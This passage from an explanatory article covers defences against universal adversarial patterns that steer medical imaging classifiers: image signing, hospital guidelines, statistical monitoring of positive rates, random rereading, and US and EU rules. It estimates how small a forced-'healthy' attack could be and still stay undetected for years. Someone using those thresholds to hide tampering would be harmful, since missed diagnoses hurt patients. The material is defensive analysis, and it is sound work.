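Access control reduces the number of people who could add an adversarial pattern to an image. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend giving each user and program only the access they need, separating medical devices from office computers on the network, and letting only approved programs run. The last measure could stop tampering software from starting. An access log would help investigators find out who had changed an image. Such controls came late to medical imaging. Until 2004, DICOM gave a viewing station no way to tell the archive which user was asking for an image.

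### Protections that few systems use

In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues reported that very few scanners could encrypt or sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures while most of their other equipment couldn't handle them, so manufacturers had little reason to add the feature. There was also no widely accepted way to distribute and renew the certificates that link each cryptographic key to its owner. A hospital can work around an old scanner by connecting it to a small computer that signs or encrypts each image before passing it on.

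More recent figures cover encryption but not signing. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves analysed 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone could reach over the internet in November and December 2025. Only five (0.14%) used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Almost all (99.56%) accepted connections addressed to a generic default name, which suggests they didn't check the names DICOM systems use to identify themselves.

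These figures probably make hospitals in general look worse than they are, since a well-protected server wouldn't be reachable from the internet. Some servers may also use encryption on other ports, and Huq and Alves work for a company that sells security products. But the scan shows that thousands of imaging servers lack basic protection. At least 321 of them ran a version of one viewing program released in 2009.

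According to DICOM's *Security* page, the standard lets manufacturers decide whether to build encryption into their products and hospitals decide whether to use it.

### What the professional guidelines recommend

In August 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) endorsed new cybersecurity guidelines for radiology, which replace a document from 2019. The main measures, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, include locked equipment, encryption, backups, firewalls, prompt security updates and lists of approved programs. Hospitals should also train staff, rehearse their response to an attack, and decide in advance who will lead it.

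Most of these measures target ransomware and data theft, but they would also make it harder for an outsider to reach the images. Two warnings apply more directly to steered diagnoses. Reza Forghani, one of the specialists who presented the guidelines, told Healthcare in Europe that staff should never load discs or USB sticks into a hospital's system without checking them carefully. *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (Hardner, 2026) reports a second warning from the guidelines, that an outside cloud or AI service can become a single point of failure. If several hospitals send their images through one such service, an intruder there could add a pattern to all the images.

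In May 2026, the ACR approved separate guidance on using AI in imaging. The ACR asks hospitals to keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each tool locally before using it, and watch for declining performance, according to Awesome Capital's *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026). Local testing on ordinary images wouldn't reveal a weakness to universal patterns, since even very accurate classifiers are vulnerable to them.

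The ACR also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps hospitals monitor how well their AI tools perform. On 1 December 2026, the ACR launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) describes the programme as the first in the world. Another American body, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, explicitly covers adversarial attacks in its guide to managing AI risks, according to EIN Presswire's *Guide issued for healthcare organizations on cyber governance frameworks*.

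### Counting the positive results

A hospital can also look for signs of an attack in the classifier's results. In the earlier screening example, the classifier labelled 9.25% of people "ill" without an attack. When an attacker altered a fifth of the images, the rate rose to 26.4% if the pattern forced "ill" and fell to 8.4% if it forced "healthy".

Suppose that the classifier processes n = 500 images a day. If p is the normal positive rate, chance alone makes the daily rate vary with a standard deviation of

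√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.0925 × 0.9075 / 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

A normal day therefore brings about 46 positive results, with a standard deviation of six or seven. An attack that forces the result "ill" would raise that to about 132 on the first day, 13 standard deviations above normal, but one that forces "healthy" would lower it only to about 42, which is within normal variation.

The small fall becomes visible only when staff add up the results of many days. A fall of size d reaches two standard deviations after

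4p(1 − p) / d² = 4 × 0.0925 × 0.9075 / 0.0085² ≈ 4,600 images,

or just over nine days. By then, the classifier would have missed about 40 more ill people than usual. Two standard deviations is also weak evidence, since chance alone produces a fall that large about 2% of the time. Three standard deviations would take three weeks. Real positive rates vary with the season and the mix of patients as well, so an actual hospital would probably need longer.

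A smaller attack could stay hidden for years, because halving the fall in the rate of "ill" results quadruples the number of images needed to detect it. If the attacker forced "healthy" on one image in 100, the fall would reach two standard deviations after about 1.9 million images, or ten years. If the attacker forced "ill" on one image in 100, the rise would reach two standard deviations after only about 4,600 images, because this changes the rate about as much as forcing "healthy" on one in five.

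Random rereading is a better way to find missed patients. Each day, a radiologist rereads a random sample of the images that the classifier labelled "healthy". In the example, 0.55% of the people with that label are ill without an attack, and 1.47% are ill when the attacker forces the label on a fifth of the images. A radiologist who reread 50 images a day and found every case would find about three missed patients in ten days without an attack, and about seven during one. That difference is about 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for the change in the positive rate over the same period.

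The radiologist has a good chance of finding these cases because the pattern leaves the signs of disease visible. Mixing some "ill" results into the sample would help, because the radiologist then wouldn't know how the classifier had labeled each image.

If an attacker altered only one image in 100, rereading wouldn't show a statistical change, because detecting one would take about 100,000 rereadings. But staff can still check the file for each missed case. If the classifier confidently called an obvious pneumonia "healthy", they could compare the copy of the X-ray it analyzed with the original.

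An insurer could use the same arithmetic to compare the clinics that send it photographs. Signatures and encryption don't stop a clinic from altering its own photographs, because it controls them from the start. A clinic with far more "melanoma" results than similar clinics would deserve an audit, although it might have more high-risk patients.

### What the law says about fooling a classifier

Regulators often call this kind of attack "evasion", which means giving a model inputs designed to make it make mistakes. The table summarises how the main American and European rules for manufacturers dealt with it in late 2026.

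| Rule | Binding on makers of medical classifiers? | What it says about evasion |
|---|---|---|
| US: section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes | Nothing specific |
| US: FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Not in its list of recommended tests |
| US: FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | No, still a draft | Names it as a threat |
| EU: Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Nothing specific |
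| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 August 2028 | Requires measures against it where appropriate |

**United States.** Section 524B took effect in March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The FDA counts even a device with a USB port as able to connect. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device must submit a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and it must provide patches, as soon as possible for the most dangerous flaws.

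Congress wrote the section with ordinary software flaws in mind. If someone published a universal pattern that worked on a commercial classifier, the manufacturer might have to treat it as a vulnerability and issue a patch. But the patch would probably require retraining the classifier, which has weakened these attacks in experiments but has not stopped all of them.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how manufacturers can meet these duties. It recommends that devices check that incoming data came from a trusted source and was not altered in transit. A classifier could do this by checking image signatures. The FDA also asks manufacturers to describe how a device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once, which is the main danger of a universal pattern.

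The recommended tests are less relevant, because a classifier could pass them all and still be easy to steer. They include penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software large amounts of random or malformed data. An X-ray with a universal pattern is a valid image file, so its format wouldn't cause an error. Random data is also very unlikely to contain a working pattern, as the random controls in Hirano and colleagues' experiments showed.

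The FDA came closer to addressing the problem in January 2025 with its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to the National Law Review, the draft lists evasion among the threats to AI devices, along with training data poisoning and model theft. The guidance was still a draft in late October 2026, and Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, notes that the draft's proposals are not current requirements.

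FDA reviewers can still raise the subject with individual manufacturers. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices. The firm's examples concern data management, poisoning and access to personal data, so it is unclear how often reviewers ask about evasion.

**European Union.** The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the security measures hospitals need to run it safely. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial attacks, but a certification body could reasonably ask about them because the state of the art now includes a large literature on them.

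Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, which include universal perturbations. Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk, and a political agreement in May 2026 kept them in that category, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

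The duty was due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, according to DLA Piper. The same agreement led to an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which delayed it to 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe, which represents the industry, had recommended a postponement. Manufacturers will be able to show that they meet the AI Act through the certification process they already use for medical devices, according to IntuitionLabs.

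Osborne Clarke explains that the European Commission has separately proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, Article 15, which contains the one explicit duty to guard against evasion, may never apply directly to medical classifiers.

Even Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks a manufacturer must test, how large the perturbations should be, or what success rate is acceptable. A manufacturer might test only image-specific attacks and consider the duty met. The published experiments suggest a more useful test, in which the tester computes new patterns against the finished classifier, aims them at "normal" as well as at each disease, and reports how many patients with each disease the classifier then misses.

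### Manufacturer or hospital?

The FDA calls cybersecurity a shared responsibility of manufacturers, hospitals, healthcare providers and patients. Section 524B and the FDA's guidance deal mainly with the manufacturer, who must build a secure device and keep it updated. The hospital runs the network, grants access and decides whether to turn on the protections its equipment offers. According to DICOM's security page, hospitals' chief information officers are responsible for protecting patients' data. American privacy law also requires hospitals to guard electronic health records against improper alteration.

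The AI Act will add duties for hospitals in August 2028, unless lawmakers move medical devices out of its main rules. Hospitals will then have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee each high-risk system, and monitor how it works. They could monitor a system by, for example, rereading a random sample of "normal" results, though the Act doesn't require this method.

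Under this division, a hospital usually can't run a white-box test because it doesn't have the classifier's weights, and the manufacturer can't see whether the hospital's network would let an altered image through. The FDA partly addresses this gap by advising manufacturers to plan for the least secure network they expect their customers to have. As long as many hospitals don't sign their images, a manufacturer who follows that advice has to assume that altered images can reach the classifier.

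Hospitals have the most influence before they buy. Eichelberg and colleagues expect manufacturers to add security features once hospitals include them in purchasing requirements. A hospital choosing a classifier could require it to check image signatures, and could ask the manufacturer for test results with targeted universal patterns.
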